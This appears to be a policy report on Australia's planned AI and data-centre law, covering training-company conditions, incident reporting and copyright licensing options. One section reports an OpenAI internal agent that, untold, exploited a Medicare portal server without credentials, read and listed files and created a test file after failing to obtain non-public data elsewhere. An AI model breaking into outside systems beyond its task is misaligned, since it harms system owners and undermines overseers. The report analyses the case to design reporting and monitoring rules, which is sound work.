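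Gilbert + Tobin noted in July that state and federal governments were also reportedly considering making data centres pay a financial benefit to their local communities. The payment could fund a library or a swimming pool, but it should come on top of the noise and water limits, because those amenities wouldn't reduce generator noise for people living nearby.

### Skills and training

The March Expectations asked operators to work with governments, unions and education providers on skills shortages. PM&C's paper would require operators to contribute to "skills and training opportunities". According to Mills, the heavier workforce duties would apply only to the top size tier.

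Much of the employment comes during construction, which complicates a local training duty. If a two-year project employs 1,000 people and 10% must be apprentices, the company needs 100 apprentices. A trade apprenticeship often takes four years, so many of them would be only halfway through when the building was finished. A company with several projects could move them to the next site, which is a good reason to measure training across all its projects. But the next site might be in another state, and the town that agreed to host the first one would lose its apprentices.

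Inspectors could use payroll and training records to count apprentices, completed qualifications and hours worked. A promise of "up to 500 jobs" would be much harder to enforce, because it can include short construction contracts and jobs at suppliers. The Tasmanian petitioners asked for permanent local employment, which inspectors could measure under the Act by counting the people still working at a centre two years after it opened.

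## Conditions on companies that train AI models in Australia

The government plans conditions specific to companies that train AI models, in addition to the duties on large data centres, while trying to persuade more of these companies to train in Australia. National Cabinet mentioned such conditions in August, but Mansour and colleagues told clients it was unclear what they were. A month later, PM&C's consultation paper grouped them under security and safety, local capability, and support for creators.

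### Why the government wants training and not only data storage

Officials explained the government's reasons at the parliamentary committee's hearing on 18 September, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026). Abigail Bradshaw heads the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. She said ASD already had access to the most advanced models, but that this access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". Chris Crozier, the Defence Department's chief AI officer, said the military couldn't depend on technology based overseas, "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off".

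These are good reasons to run AI models in Australia, but they don't require anyone to train the models there. If an undersea cable failed during a conflict, Defence could still use a model trained overseas, as long as it had a copy and enough local computers to run it.

Local training wouldn't give Australia control over supply either. Kim and Brown (2026), in *AI in Australia's interests: Answering the call*, pointed out that in mid-2026 US export controls led to the removal of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and that only organisations vetted by the US government could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6. An American company with a training site in Queensland would still have to obey US export law. Kim and Brown therefore want Australia to develop its own backup using trusted open source models.

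Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary at the industry department, said attracting AI training would "bring some of our best and brightest home", and that the AI Safety Institute had already hired Australians back from Silicon Valley. But the institute hired them before any leading company trained its models in Australia. A training site needs electricians and technicians, but the researchers who design the model can work from San Francisco.

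A better reason to want companies to train in Australia is the influence it would give the government. According to Cameron Gifford, a deputy secretary at PM&C, the government wanted "access and influence" with companies that train in Australia, which would make it much easier for police to talk to them about dangerous misuse of their products. A company that has spent billions of dollars on Australian buildings and power contracts has more to lose by ignoring the police than one that only sells subscriptions from overseas. Any very large data centre would give the government some of this influence, but training could bring in far bigger investments than local customers would justify.

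Some Australian companies think this relies too much on foreign companies. Hendry (2026), in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*, reported that local technology companies and AI experts wanted the government to build domestic capability from the ground up, and to buy from local firms even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. PM&C's paper defines "sovereign AI capability" more broadly, to include developing AI in Australia, partnering with leading AI firms and adopting AI across the economy. A site owned and run by a US company could therefore count towards it.

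### What the companies have planned

Anthropic has shown the most specific interest in training in Australia, which it reportedly wanted to make its second-largest training location. Ifeng Technology (2026), a Chinese news site relaying a report in the *Australian Financial Review*, said that Anthropic's confidential tender sought 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, with at least 1 gigawatt in use by the end of 2027. That would be within months of the new law, if Parliament passes it on time. Anthropic's memorandum with the government covers cooperation on AI safety research.

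In September, Anthropic leased its first Australian site, at the Western Downs Digital Park in Queensland (iTnews, *Anthropic signs first Australian data centre agreement*). Queensland's premier, David Crisafulli, said the company would set up there and the park should open in 2027 (Dunya News, *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says*). Kanchwala's *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre* gives the planned size of the whole campus as 2.16 gigawatts and describes its purpose as "AI workloads". That phrase covers both training and answering customers' questions, so the lease does not commit Anthropic to training Claude in Australia. Jenna Priestley, an assistant secretary in the Attorney-General's Department, told the September hearing that copyright law was the leading companies' "key concern".

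OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also sent representatives to the inquiry in October, according to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026). OpenAI had to explain a security breach, and its commitments there were about safety.

### The three conditions

Besides reporting certain incidents, companies would have to meet "binding safety and security baselines", International Business Times reported. Mills gave a similar account but wrote that companies "could" face minimum expectations, which is safer wording while the proposal is under consultation. A security baseline might require a company to protect its model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards.

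Bradshaw suggested also requiring companies to give government agencies early access to new models for testing, and the committee adopted this in its October letter. For example, if ASD found that an unreleased model could break into a common type of hospital software, hospitals could fix the software before criminals got the model. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the committee's letter, which makes the committee's agreement with government officials a little less impressive.

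**Local capability, skills, research and innovation.** The March Expectations asked developers to give Australian start-ups and researchers access to computing on favourable terms. In November the committee's final report recommended reserving some capacity for domestic use, according to Telecompaper. If a 200 MW training site had to reserve 5%, Australians would get 10 MW, which would be a lot of computing for university researchers. That would power about 7,000 chips, assuming each needs 1.4 kW including cooling.

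The same 5% could be nearly worthless, depending on the details. A company might offer its oldest chips, charge the full commercial price, or take the machines back whenever it was busy. An enforceable condition would have to specify the type of chip, the price and the number of hours. It could also partly satisfy the local companies that Hendry reported on, if they were allowed to train their own models on the reserved chips.

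Companies would have to support people in the creative and media sectors, including writers, musicians, artists and journalists. This support depends on the separate decision about copyright.

### The OpenAI agent that breached a Medicare portal

The Medicare portal that OpenAI's agent broke into was a public website with aggregate data on health spending. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Albanese was extremely concerned when he revealed the breach on 24 September, and that he thought OpenAI had taken too long to disclose it. AsiaOne dated the breach to 18 July, but government documents tabled in Parliament on 23 November dated it to around 4 or 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.

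Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from the documents. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file.

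OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as also saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". The known damage was therefore small, but it is more worrying that nobody had told the agent to break in and that OpenAI took weeks to notice.

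The news reached the people responsible for AI safety about three months after the breach. The delay had three parts, and a different rule would shorten each:

| Stage | Length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI recorded it internally, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | A duty to monitor agents during training and testing |
| From that record until OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September | At least 29 days | A reporting deadline |
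| From the email until the AI Safety Institute and the Prime Minister's office knew | 9 days | A named agency with a staffed contact point |

Staff at Services Australia saw OpenAI's email during a daily check of the public inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. On 18 September, eight days after the government received the email, Bradshaw told the committee that ASD was learning about misbehaving agents "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations".

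The breach moved the debate from data centres towards the conduct of AI companies. PM&C's consultation notice, published a week before Albanese's disclosure, did not include the safety of AI models among its topics. By mid-November the government had set up a taskforce, completed a rapid review and promised a regulator for frontier AI. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua. He also said OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't.

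### What companies would report, to whom and by when

The government has promised to require companies to report incidents but has announced few details. Press accounts of the September proposal mention "federal authorities" without naming an agency or a deadline, and in November Albanese said only that companies would have to report incidents quickly.

A reportable incident will be hard to define. If the definition required injury, financial loss or stolen personal data, OpenAI might not have had to report the Medicare breach. If it included every attempt by an agent to get past a barrier, it would also cover the failed attempt on the health statistics agency, which would have been a useful warning. But OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. If one in a million of two billion runs involved a blocked attempt, OpenAI alone would have 2,000 incidents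 to report. A workable definition might require an individual report whenever an agent gets into an outside system without permission, and a periodic summary of failed attempts.

When a reporting deadline starts matters more than how long it is. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did, but would not have affected the 54 days before 12 August. A deadline that starts at discovery could even give companies a reason not to look for incidents, so the law needs to require monitoring as well as reporting.

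Australia's critical infrastructure law already requires operators to report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. But the duty falls on the organisation under attack, and Services Australia couldn't have reported a breach it didn't know about. The Department of Home Affairs is separately consulting on how the law's definition of a cyber incident should treat software agents and AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources explained that the National AI Plan relies on the government's existing crisis management framework for major AI incidents. That framework organises the response once somebody has reported the incident.

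The regulator promised in November would be a better choice to receive the reports than the AI Safety Institute, which can't penalise a company for reporting late. After a similar breach, a company could report to the regulator, which would warn ASD and the owner of the affected website. The institute, which assesses models, could then test whether the company's other models behaved the same way. The government would still have to make sure the institute heard about the breach in less than nine days.

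### Building, company or model

A condition can apply to a data centre, a company or a model, and the choice affects which developers the condition covers. In the table below, the developer in the last two rows does not train models in Australia.

| What the developer does | Duty on the training site | Duty on companies that train in Australia | Duty on models sold in Australia | Duty on companies that sell AI in Australia |
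|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a model in Queensland and sells it in Australia | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Starts training in Queensland, finishes in Texas, sells the model in Australia | Queensland part only | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Trains a model abroad and sells it in Australia | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Tests an unreleased agent abroad and sells other models in Australia | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

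A legal duty attached to the data centre is the easiest to inspect, but it could fall on the wrong company. If Anthropic rents space in another company's data centre, the landlord can report how much power the computers use but not whether a model has tried to escape its test environment. The developer would therefore have to be responsible for the model, though the landlord could reasonably be responsible for locks and guards.

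Training in two countries is a harder case. A company could do 95% of the computing in Queensland, then move the unfinished model to Texas to train it to refuse dangerous requests. If the conditions covered only the work done in Australia, ASD would test a different model from the one customers used, and the company wouldn't have to report incidents that happened during the training in Texas. Applying the conditions to the finished model would be better. The government could enforce them even on work in Texas, as long as the company wanted to keep using its Queensland site.

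The law must also specify how much training counts. If it covered only models that had more than half their training in Australia, a company could avoid it by doing 49% of the training there. A threshold based on a fixed amount of computing is harder to avoid. The European Union, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. If the chips in a 100 MW data centre did 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful operations a second, they would pass the EU's threshold in about four days, while a university that rented 1% of them would need more than a year.

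A 10 MW site with the same chips would pass it in about 39 days, but the proposed federal energy and water duties would apply only to sites of 30 MW or more. The training conditions therefore need their own threshold, or a company could train a powerful model in a data centre too small for the law to cover.

Officials told the September hearing that Australia had no locally trained cutting-edge models, so OpenAI almost certainly developed the agent in the Medicare case (the last row of the table) elsewhere. A duty on models sold in Australia would not have covered the agent either, because it was internal. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, treated controls on training and internal use as a separate gap from safety evidence before a model's release. Australia's November safeguards are meant for companies developing frontier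 AI, and the bill could define those companies broadly enough to include a developer that sells its products in Australia but trains its models elsewhere. The EU already regulates general-purpose models on its market wherever their developers trained them.

### Would the conditions make AI safer?

Conditions on a few companies could have a wide effect because one model may serve customers worldwide. If ASD found a dangerous flaw in a model trained in Queensland and the developer fixed it, users in Canada and Japan would also benefit. The government would also have an unusually strong means of enforcement. Losing access to a gigawatt of computing in the middle of a training run could delay a company's next model by months, whereas a fine might have little effect on a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

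Reporting should cost companies little, and OpenAI says it would accept the requirement. Reporting would also give ASD information that it now gets from journalists. It would be more useful if several countries shared their reports and test results, and Australia already works with an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI.

The argument against location-based conditions is that they would currently apply to almost no one, because the most capable models Australians use are trained abroad. Even if Anthropic trained Claude in Queensland, the conditions would not cover competitors that stayed in the United States or China. Nor would they work against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company selling them in Australia or seeking a site there.

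Location-based conditions could also discourage the investment they depend on. Suppose two American companies sell similar chatbots in Australia. One trains its models in Queensland, and has to give ASD early access, report incidents and pay for inspections. The other trains in Texas, has none of these obligations, and can still sell to Australians. If the conditions are expensive, the first company has a reason to move its next training run to Texas. The government would then lose the access and influence Gifford wanted.

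The bill could avoid most of this by separating the conditions. Incident reporting and independent evaluation could apply to every frontier developer that does business in Australia, including those that train abroad. Reserved computing for local researchers and physical security for the training site make sense only where there is a site, so the government could negotiate them with each company that wants to build one. Early access for ASD could go in either group. Making it a condition of training in Australia would give ASD access to fewer models, but the government could deny a site to any company that refused. If the condition applied to every seller instead, a company could refuse and withdraw its model from a fairly small market.

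## Copyright: what "the artist's control" over AI training means

Australian law already requires permission for most of the copying involved in AI training. In July, Albanese promised creators control of their work but did not define control, which can mean much less than requiring their permission.

### Training under the Copyright Act 1968

A novelist in Hobart who publishes an ebook gets copyright automatically. Under the Copyright Act 1968, others need her permission to reproduce the book or a substantial part of it, unless an exception applies.

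To train a model on the book, a company copies it several times. It downloads the file, converts it to plain text, saves the text in a dataset with millions of other works, and loads it into its chips' memory in small pieces. The company has made these copies even if the finished model contains no readable copy of the book. *No free pass for AI*, a note to clients from the law firm Hamilton Locke, treats unauthorised scraping and reproduction as infringement in most circumstances.

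The Act protects the novelist's words but not her ideas or style. A model could therefore write gloomy detective stories set in Hobart without infringing her copyright, even if the company infringed it by copying the book for training.

Australia's "fair dealing" exceptions cover only research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, news reporting, legal advice and proceedings, and access for people with a disability. A use must fit one of these purposes and also be fair. An AI company might argue that training is research, but copying whole books that were on sale, in order to build a commercial product, would count heavily against it. The Act also allows some temporary copies, which might include text passing through a chip's memory but are very unlikely to include a saved dataset.

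Australia has no equivalent to the general "fair use" exception in United States copyright law. That exception isn't limited to a fixed list of purposes, so a judge can apply it to a new technology, though American courts still disagree about whether it covers AI training.

### The October 2025 decision and the consultations

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission's interim report proposed adding text and data mining to the list. The law firm Thomson Geer (2025) described the proposal as a new fair dealing defence. The Commission thought the change would support research, innovation and follow-on creativity while balancing the interests of copyright owners, according to MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI*.

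Attorney-General Rowland rejected the idea on 26 October. In *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, she said an exception would let AI developers use creators' works "for free and without permission".

A government could change just one of those two features, for example by letting companies train on any novel if they paid a set fee. That would differ from the exception Rowland ruled out, but the Hobart novelist still could not refuse. The October decision therefore protected her more clearly against going unpaid than against having her work used without her consent.

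The next morning the presenter Sabra Lane asked twice whether authors could stop companies from using their books at all. Rowland, in *ABC Radio Interview*, answered that the Act had "avenues" for this, but that there was "a lot of conjecture" about whether the law was clear enough. Her answer was surprisingly cautious, because authors need no special right to refuse if the law already requires their permission. The practical difficulty for authors is proving what a company copied, and where.

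Rowland's department had been consulting on copyright and AI since early 2024, through a reference group that includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, publishers, libraries and creators' organisations. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG)*, the department asked members in 2024 about the use of copyright material in AI systems, and then about transparency. In October 2025 it turned to licensing, the copyright status of material made with AI, and cheaper enforcement.

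The last item is narrower than it first appeared. Rowland promised in a release to explore a small claims forum for enforcing "existing rights", but the department's page limits the discussion to infringement by AI outputs. Under that version, the novelist could use the forum if a chatbot reproduced a chapter of her book, but not if a company copied the book for training and the chatbot never repeated it.

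The department gathered responses until December 2025, according to IP Australia's *Key copyright policy priorities*. In April 2026 the government was still looking for ways to "encourage innovation while protecting and supporting Australian creators", according to a statement reproduced in Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026). The government had published no draft amendment to the Copyright Act when Albanese spoke in July.

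### What Albanese promised and what he left out

Albanese said that writers, musicians, artists and journalists "must retain ownership and control of their work". He said companies should not train AI on Australian books, music, art or news "without the artist's control", including control of "the price and value of their work". He didn't mention text and data mining, but Corrs Chambers Westgarth told clients that the speech had confirmed the October decision.

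An author might want six different things from a promise like this:

| Element | What it would give the author | In Albanese's words? |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | She holds the copyright and can sell or license it | Yes |
| Prior permission | A company must ask before it copies | No |
| Power to refuse | She can say no whatever the company offers | No |
| Power to set the price | She decides what a licence costs | Yes |
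| Payment | She receives money when a company uses her work | Only through price |
| Credit | The company names her or her book | No |

Creators' groups interpreted the promise more broadly. AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026) quoted Lucy Hayward of the Australian Society of Authors, who said that AI companies must "seek permission and offer payment". Claire Pullen of the Australian Writers' Guild looked forward to a framework built on "consent, credit and compensation". Jenke (2026), in *'Copyright Is Not Up For Negotiation'*, quoted Dean Ormston, head of the songwriters' collecting society APRA AMCOS, who thought the Prime Minister had made it clear that "permission and payment must be sought".

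A law can give authors control over AI training without requiring their permission, and the difference matters when an author doesn't respond. Suppose an AI company emails the Hobart novelist and she never replies, because she is ill or no longer uses the address. The company can't use her book if the law requires permission, but it can if the law lets authors opt out. A minister could describe either rule as giving her control, since she could have stopped the company under both.

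Albanese's promise that artists will control the price of their work suggests that AI companies would need their permission to use it. Sellers can set a price because they can refuse a lower offer. If a company may use a novel without its author's agreement, someone else, such as a tribunal, has to decide what the company pays. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth also thought control of price suggests voluntary, negotiated licences, though it considered collective or statutory licensing possible. Annabelle Herd, who heads the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA), took the speech to mean that artists decide what their work is worth and "who may use it".

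The missing word became important in September, when Senator David Pocock tabled slides setting out two options for consultation. Under both, copyright owners who didn't want AI training would have to block it with digital protections, according to EconoTimes' *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (2026). In a letter to Albanese, News/Media Alliance (2026), an American publishers' group, and other organisations wrote that the government was "flipping the default". A fortnight later the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) quoted his July words back to him and wrote that his government "appears to have reversed" its commitment to artists. The government could reply that an author who can block training still has control. That fits the word "control" but not the promise about price so well, because somebody else could already have set the price for an author who hadn't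 blocked training.

Credit gets the least attention. Australian law already gives authors a right of attribution when someone reproduces or publishes their work, unless it is reasonable to leave out the name, and authors keep that right even if they sell the copyright. A company could probably satisfy this right by listing the novel among its training data, but it couldn't sensibly name every author who influenced each answer.

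Albanese said that anything less than the artist's control is theft. Copyright infringement is mainly a civil wrong, so the owner has to sue, although deliberate copying on a commercial scale can be a crime. If Parliament let companies copy books for a fee without asking the copyright owners, the copying would legally be neither theft nor infringement, and Albanese would have legalised something he had called theft.

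### Employed journalists, open websites and works already used

A newspaper's staff reporter usually has little control over whether her articles are used to train AI. Under the Act, the publisher owns most of the copyright in articles its employees write, while the reporter keeps rights over reuse in books and some photocopying. If the publisher licensed its archive to an AI company, she could not refuse or set the fee, even though Albanese named journalists in his promise. A freelancer normally owns the copyright in her articles unless her contract says otherwise. Copyright in music is also divided, and a record company often owns the recording while the songwriter or a music publisher owns the song.

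Parliament could treat "the artist" as whoever owns the copyright. Albanese came close to this when he spoke of "artists or rights holders". News Corp would then control its newspapers' articles, and its reporters would share in the money only if their employer agreed. AdNews reported that Michael Miller, who chairs the company's Australian business, urged the government to "move fast". Giving reporters their own veto would be a much bigger change to copyright and employment law, and the government has not proposed it.

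An AI company needs permission to copy an illustrator's drawings for training in Australia, even if she has put them on her own website for anyone to see. If she posted them on a social network, she may have already given that permission by accepting terms of service that let the network reuse her drawings or license them to others.

An opt-out would protect the drawings on her own site better than copies elsewhere. She could use a robots.txt file to ask automated software not to collect the site's contents. News/Media Alliance called such instructions unworkable. Even if every AI company obeyed the file, it would not cover copies that a gallery or fan had posted on other sites.

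Albanese made an exception for government information. He wanted disaster warnings and travel advice to reach as many people as possible, including those who never visit official websites. This is consistent with his promise to artists, because the government generally owns the copyright in such material and can let anyone use it. But training is a poor way to distribute flood warnings, because a model may repeat an outdated one. An AI system that looks up the current page would be safer, and doesn't require training a model on the warning.

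Some creative and cultural work has no copyright owner to control its use. Morrow (2026), in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity*, pointed out that much First Nations cultural knowledge sits outside copyright. A community may have told a story for centuries, with no identifiable author and no copyright left to enforce, so stronger copyright would not let that community refuse AI training on it.

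Works that companies have already used are harder to deal with. The Point's *‘A tax haven for cultural content’* (2026) reports that Paul Dempsey of the band Something for Kate said he had found that its entire catalogue had been "scraped" in the United States. A 2027 law would normally apply only to later copying, and a company can't easily remove one band's songs from a finished model without retraining it. Compensation for past copying in Australia therefore depends on existing law. Copyright owners generally have six years to sue, so the deadline for a copy made in early 2021 would pass in early 2027, just as the bill is due in Parliament.

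On 20 November Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against developers including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. The Queenslander's *Artists eye class action over AI copyright 'theft'* (2026) reported that artists were being encouraged to consider joining legal action over the alleged scraping of their work. Bansal's *AI is learning from creators' work* (2026) contrasted the potential lawsuit with proposals for a payment scheme. Under such a scheme, companies could train on artists' work once they paid, but the claimants would argue that companies should never have trained on it without their consent. Parliament could accommodate both by providing that payments for future training don't settle claims over past training.

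### Australian books, foreign computers

The Copyright Act covers copying in Australia. If an American company downloads the Hobart novel to computers in Texas and trains a model there, whether it needed permission depends on American law. Copyright treaties require the United States to protect the novelist's book as it protects American ones, but she would have to sue there, and the company could argue fair use.

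Now suppose the company sells the model to Australians as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer in Perth several pages of her novel, she may have a claim in Australia over those pages. She probably has no claim if it only writes competent crime fiction.

She could argue that the model itself is an unlawful copy of her book, and that the company imported it. That would be difficult because the model is a set of numbers, and customers can use it over the internet while it stays on a computer in Texas. England's High Court, whose decisions don't bind Australian courts, rejected a similar argument in November 2025, when the picture agency Getty Images claimed that an image model trained abroad was an infringing copy.

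This is the largest gap between the July pledge and the law. Albanese did not limit his promise to training in Australia, so to keep it in full, Parliament would have to regulate the sale of models as well as the copying. It could, for example, require a company that sells a model in Australia to show that it had licences for the Australian works in its training data. The EU has taken a step in this direction by requiring developers that put general-purpose models on its market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. EU lawmakers intended that duty to apply wherever the training took place.

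So far the Australian proposals are narrower. In recommendation 31, the parliamentary committee asks the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid by companies training large language models in Australia. That wouldn't help Dempsey with songs that a company scraped in the United States. The Copyright Agency (2025), which collects licence fees for authors, publishers and artists, told the Attorney-General's Department that it would raise the issue of compensation for overseas training separately, because the consultation paper did not cover it.

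Because copyright is territorial, training in Australia is also more burdensome than Albanese's references to "Australian" works suggest. Australia protects foreign works from being copied within its borders, so a company that trained a model in Queensland would need permission for American, French and Indian books even if it used no Australian ones.

Foreign authors could lose from a weaker Australian law for the same reason. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, warned members in *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books* (2026) that the change would apply to authors from any country. Dempsey said Australia could become a "laundering haven", where companies used the world's creative work on terms they couldn't get elsewhere.

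### Would strict rules send training abroad?

Some in the technology industry argue that strict copyright rules can hurt the people they are meant to protect. A company can train on Australian books in the United States, perhaps without paying anyone, and then sell the model in Australia. The writers then get no money, and Australia loses the data centre. The independent MP Scamps said in *Adjournment Debate on AI and the Future of the Arts* that Scott Farquhar, chair of the Tech Council of Australia, had claimed that no company could both train a model in Australia and reach agreements with copyright owners. According to EconoTimes, the September consultation paper gave a milder warning that unclear or heavy requirements could divert projects to other markets.

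The best evidence for this argument is the number of owners. Hamilton Locke said Anthropic had found it commercially difficult to identify and license works from many smaller owners, though it had not sought an exemption from copyright law. If a company needed separate licences for five million works, at one hour of staff time each, the job would occupy about 2,700 people for a year. Licensing many works at once through publishers and collecting societies would be much faster, but they can't license works for owners they don't represent unless the law lets them.

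Creators reply that AI companies have barely tried to license their work. APRA AMCOS told the parliamentary committee that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. ARIA called Farquhar's claim nonsense, according to Scamps, who noted that AI companies were already signing agreements with record labels and publishers worldwide. The Copyright Agency knew of no market failure in licensing text and images. Hayward accused the companies of using data centre investment as leverage to lobby for a change in the law instead of negotiating.

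This reply is convincing for large catalogues. One agreement with a record company can cover hundreds of thousands of recordings, and AI companies that can sign such agreements in New York can also sign them in Sydney. It is less convincing for a self-published novelist or a photographer without an agent. Bell (2026), a Melbourne lawyer, asked whether smaller creators would have meaningful bargaining power even if companies had to get permission. The lack of requests over four years is also weaker evidence than it looks, because companies that trained their models abroad may not have thought they needed Australian licences.

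The technology industry is right that Australia's law has not stopped companies from using Australian work in other countries. But a weaker law would not get authors paid, because a company that could train for free in Queensland would have no more reason to pay them than it has in Texas. Authors would gain only if the law required payment and they were willing to sell. If the Hobart novelist doesn't want her book used at all, a law that let companies train on it in Queensland without her permission, as long as they paid, would leave her worse off, because she can refuse permission there now.

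## Licensing models for AI training, tested against the July pledge

Two months after Albanese promised artists control over AI training, his government was consulting confidentially on ways to let companies train on work without its owners' permission. Most of the models under discussion involve payment, but they differ in who sets the price and whether an author can refuse.

### The options of October 2025 and September 2026

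The Attorney-General's Department first raised licensing with its copyright reference group in October 2025. LexBlog listed three options from that consultation: keep voluntary licensing, create a compulsory statutory licence like the one for schools, libraries and governments, or set up a scheme run by collecting societies, which license the work of many creators at once and divide the fees among them. MinterEllison noted that the government had never before seriously considered a paid collective licence for AI.

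On 15 September 2026 the independent senator David Pocock tabled screenshots of consultation slides titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) described two options. The quota option would let an AI company that had signed enough deals with rights holders train on any other Australian material that wasn't digitally protected. The collective option would have the company sign deals with collecting societies and similar organisations, which would also cover work by non-members. Both options relied partly on negotiation but dropped the rule that a company needs each owner's permission.

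According to EconoTimes, the slides did not specify the quota's size or duration, and a company that had filled the quota would pay nothing more. Under the collective option, either a central administrator or a collecting society could distribute the money. That may be why Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) described this option as a central fund for creators.

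Pocock told the Senate that the proposal "flips the protection on copyright". Michaelia Cash, the Coalition's shadow attorney-general, called it "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". Her description fits the quota option well, because a company could copy most works without paying their owners, but it fits the collective option less well, because owners who hadn't opted out would get a share of the money.

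The government replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have control and compensation. On 29 September Attorney-General Rowland said the government favoured voluntary licensing and was not pursuing a broad text and data mining exception, EconoTimes reported. In October 2025 she had ruled out a text and data mining exception without the qualifier "broad". Her September statement didn't exclude the quota option, which the government could describe as a narrow exception.

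### One novelist and one developer

Suppose a developer plans to train a model in Queensland and wants to include the Hobart novelist's latest book in the training data. The developer would pay A$50 for a licence, but the novelist wouldn't accept less than A$500.

Under voluntary licensing, the current system, the developer has to ask the novelist for permission, or her publisher if it holds the right. The two sides can't agree on a price, so the developer trains its model without the book. The novelist could join a collecting society and let it negotiate for her, and the licence would still be voluntary because she chose to join.

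A statutory licence is a legal right to use works without the copyright owner's permission, in return for a payment that the law sets or supervises. Australian schools already copy books this way. They pay the Copyright Agency, and the Copyright Tribunal can set the rate if the two sides can't agree. If Parliament created a similar licence for AI and the tribunal chose A$50 a book, a developer could copy a novel over the novelist's objection, and the novelist would receive A$50 less administration costs. The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying it understood the government was considering a conditional approval "close to a form of statutory authorisation".

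An extended collective licence also covers creators who don't belong to the collecting society that grants it, usually with a right to opt out. Nordic countries have used such licences for decades in areas such as broadcasting. If the novelist isn't a member and doesn't opt out, the developer can use her book at a price it has agreed with the society. Suppose the developer pays A$10 million for 200,000 books, or A$50 each. If the society can't find the owners of 40,000 of them, A$2 million goes unclaimed, and the law has to specify who gets it.

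Under a licensing quota, the developer might have to sign 20 deals. It would naturally approach large publishers and record companies, and after the 20th deal it could copy the novel without paying if the novelist hadn't protected it. If 60 companies were big enough to interest the developer, each would know that the developer needed only a third of them. A company that held out might get nothing, so all 60 would have a reason to accept a low offer quickly. The quota would therefore hold down prices even for the owners who got deals.

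If a quota counted only the number of deals, the developer could also meet it by signing 20 small, cheap ones. A minimum total payment would be harder to avoid.

### Opting out through digital protections

Both options in the September slides depend on what counts as protecting a work. Suppose the novelist's publisher sells her ebook with encryption that prevents copying, and a pirate removes the encryption and posts the file online. If the law covers only works that were protected in the file the developer copied, the developer can train on the pirated copy. If the owner can instead protect a work by objecting to training, for example in a public register, the developer can't use any copy once the owner has objected.

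A register would be easier for a developer to check, but authors would have to register their works. News/Media Alliance and the other groups that wrote to Albanese on 19 October called registries burdensome and said opt-outs had not worked in the European Union. An author might easily register one book, but a photographer with 60,000 pictures would need a way to register them all at once, and would still lose control of any picture a developer had copied before she registered it.

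The British government no longer prefers a broad copyright exception for AI training with an opt-out, according to Wired-GOV's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). Baroness Keeley, who chairs the parliamentary committee that examined the idea, said it would have been unworkable and unfair to individual copyright owners.

An opt-out can still be useful in a paid scheme. An extended collective licence with a simple, permanent opt-out would pay authors who don't mind their books being in a training set, and let the others stay out by filing one form. An opt-out works worst under the quota option, where an author who misses the form also goes unpaid.

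### Which models keep the July promise?

The novelist's position depends on the model. For the schemes with an opt-out, the table assumes that she hasn't used it.

| Model | Must the developer ask her? | Can she refuse? | Who sets the price? | Does she get paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licensing | Yes | Yes | She and the developer, or a society she has joined | Only if she agrees to a licence |
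| Statutory licence | No | No | Negotiators for each side, or a tribunal | Yes, if the administrator can find her |
| Extended collective licence | No | By opting out | The collecting society and the developer | Yes, if the society can find her |
| Central fund with digital opt-out | No | By protecting her work | The Act or the fund's administrator | A share of the fund |
| Licensing quota with digital opt-out | No | By protecting her work | Nobody, unless she has a deal | Only if she has a deal |

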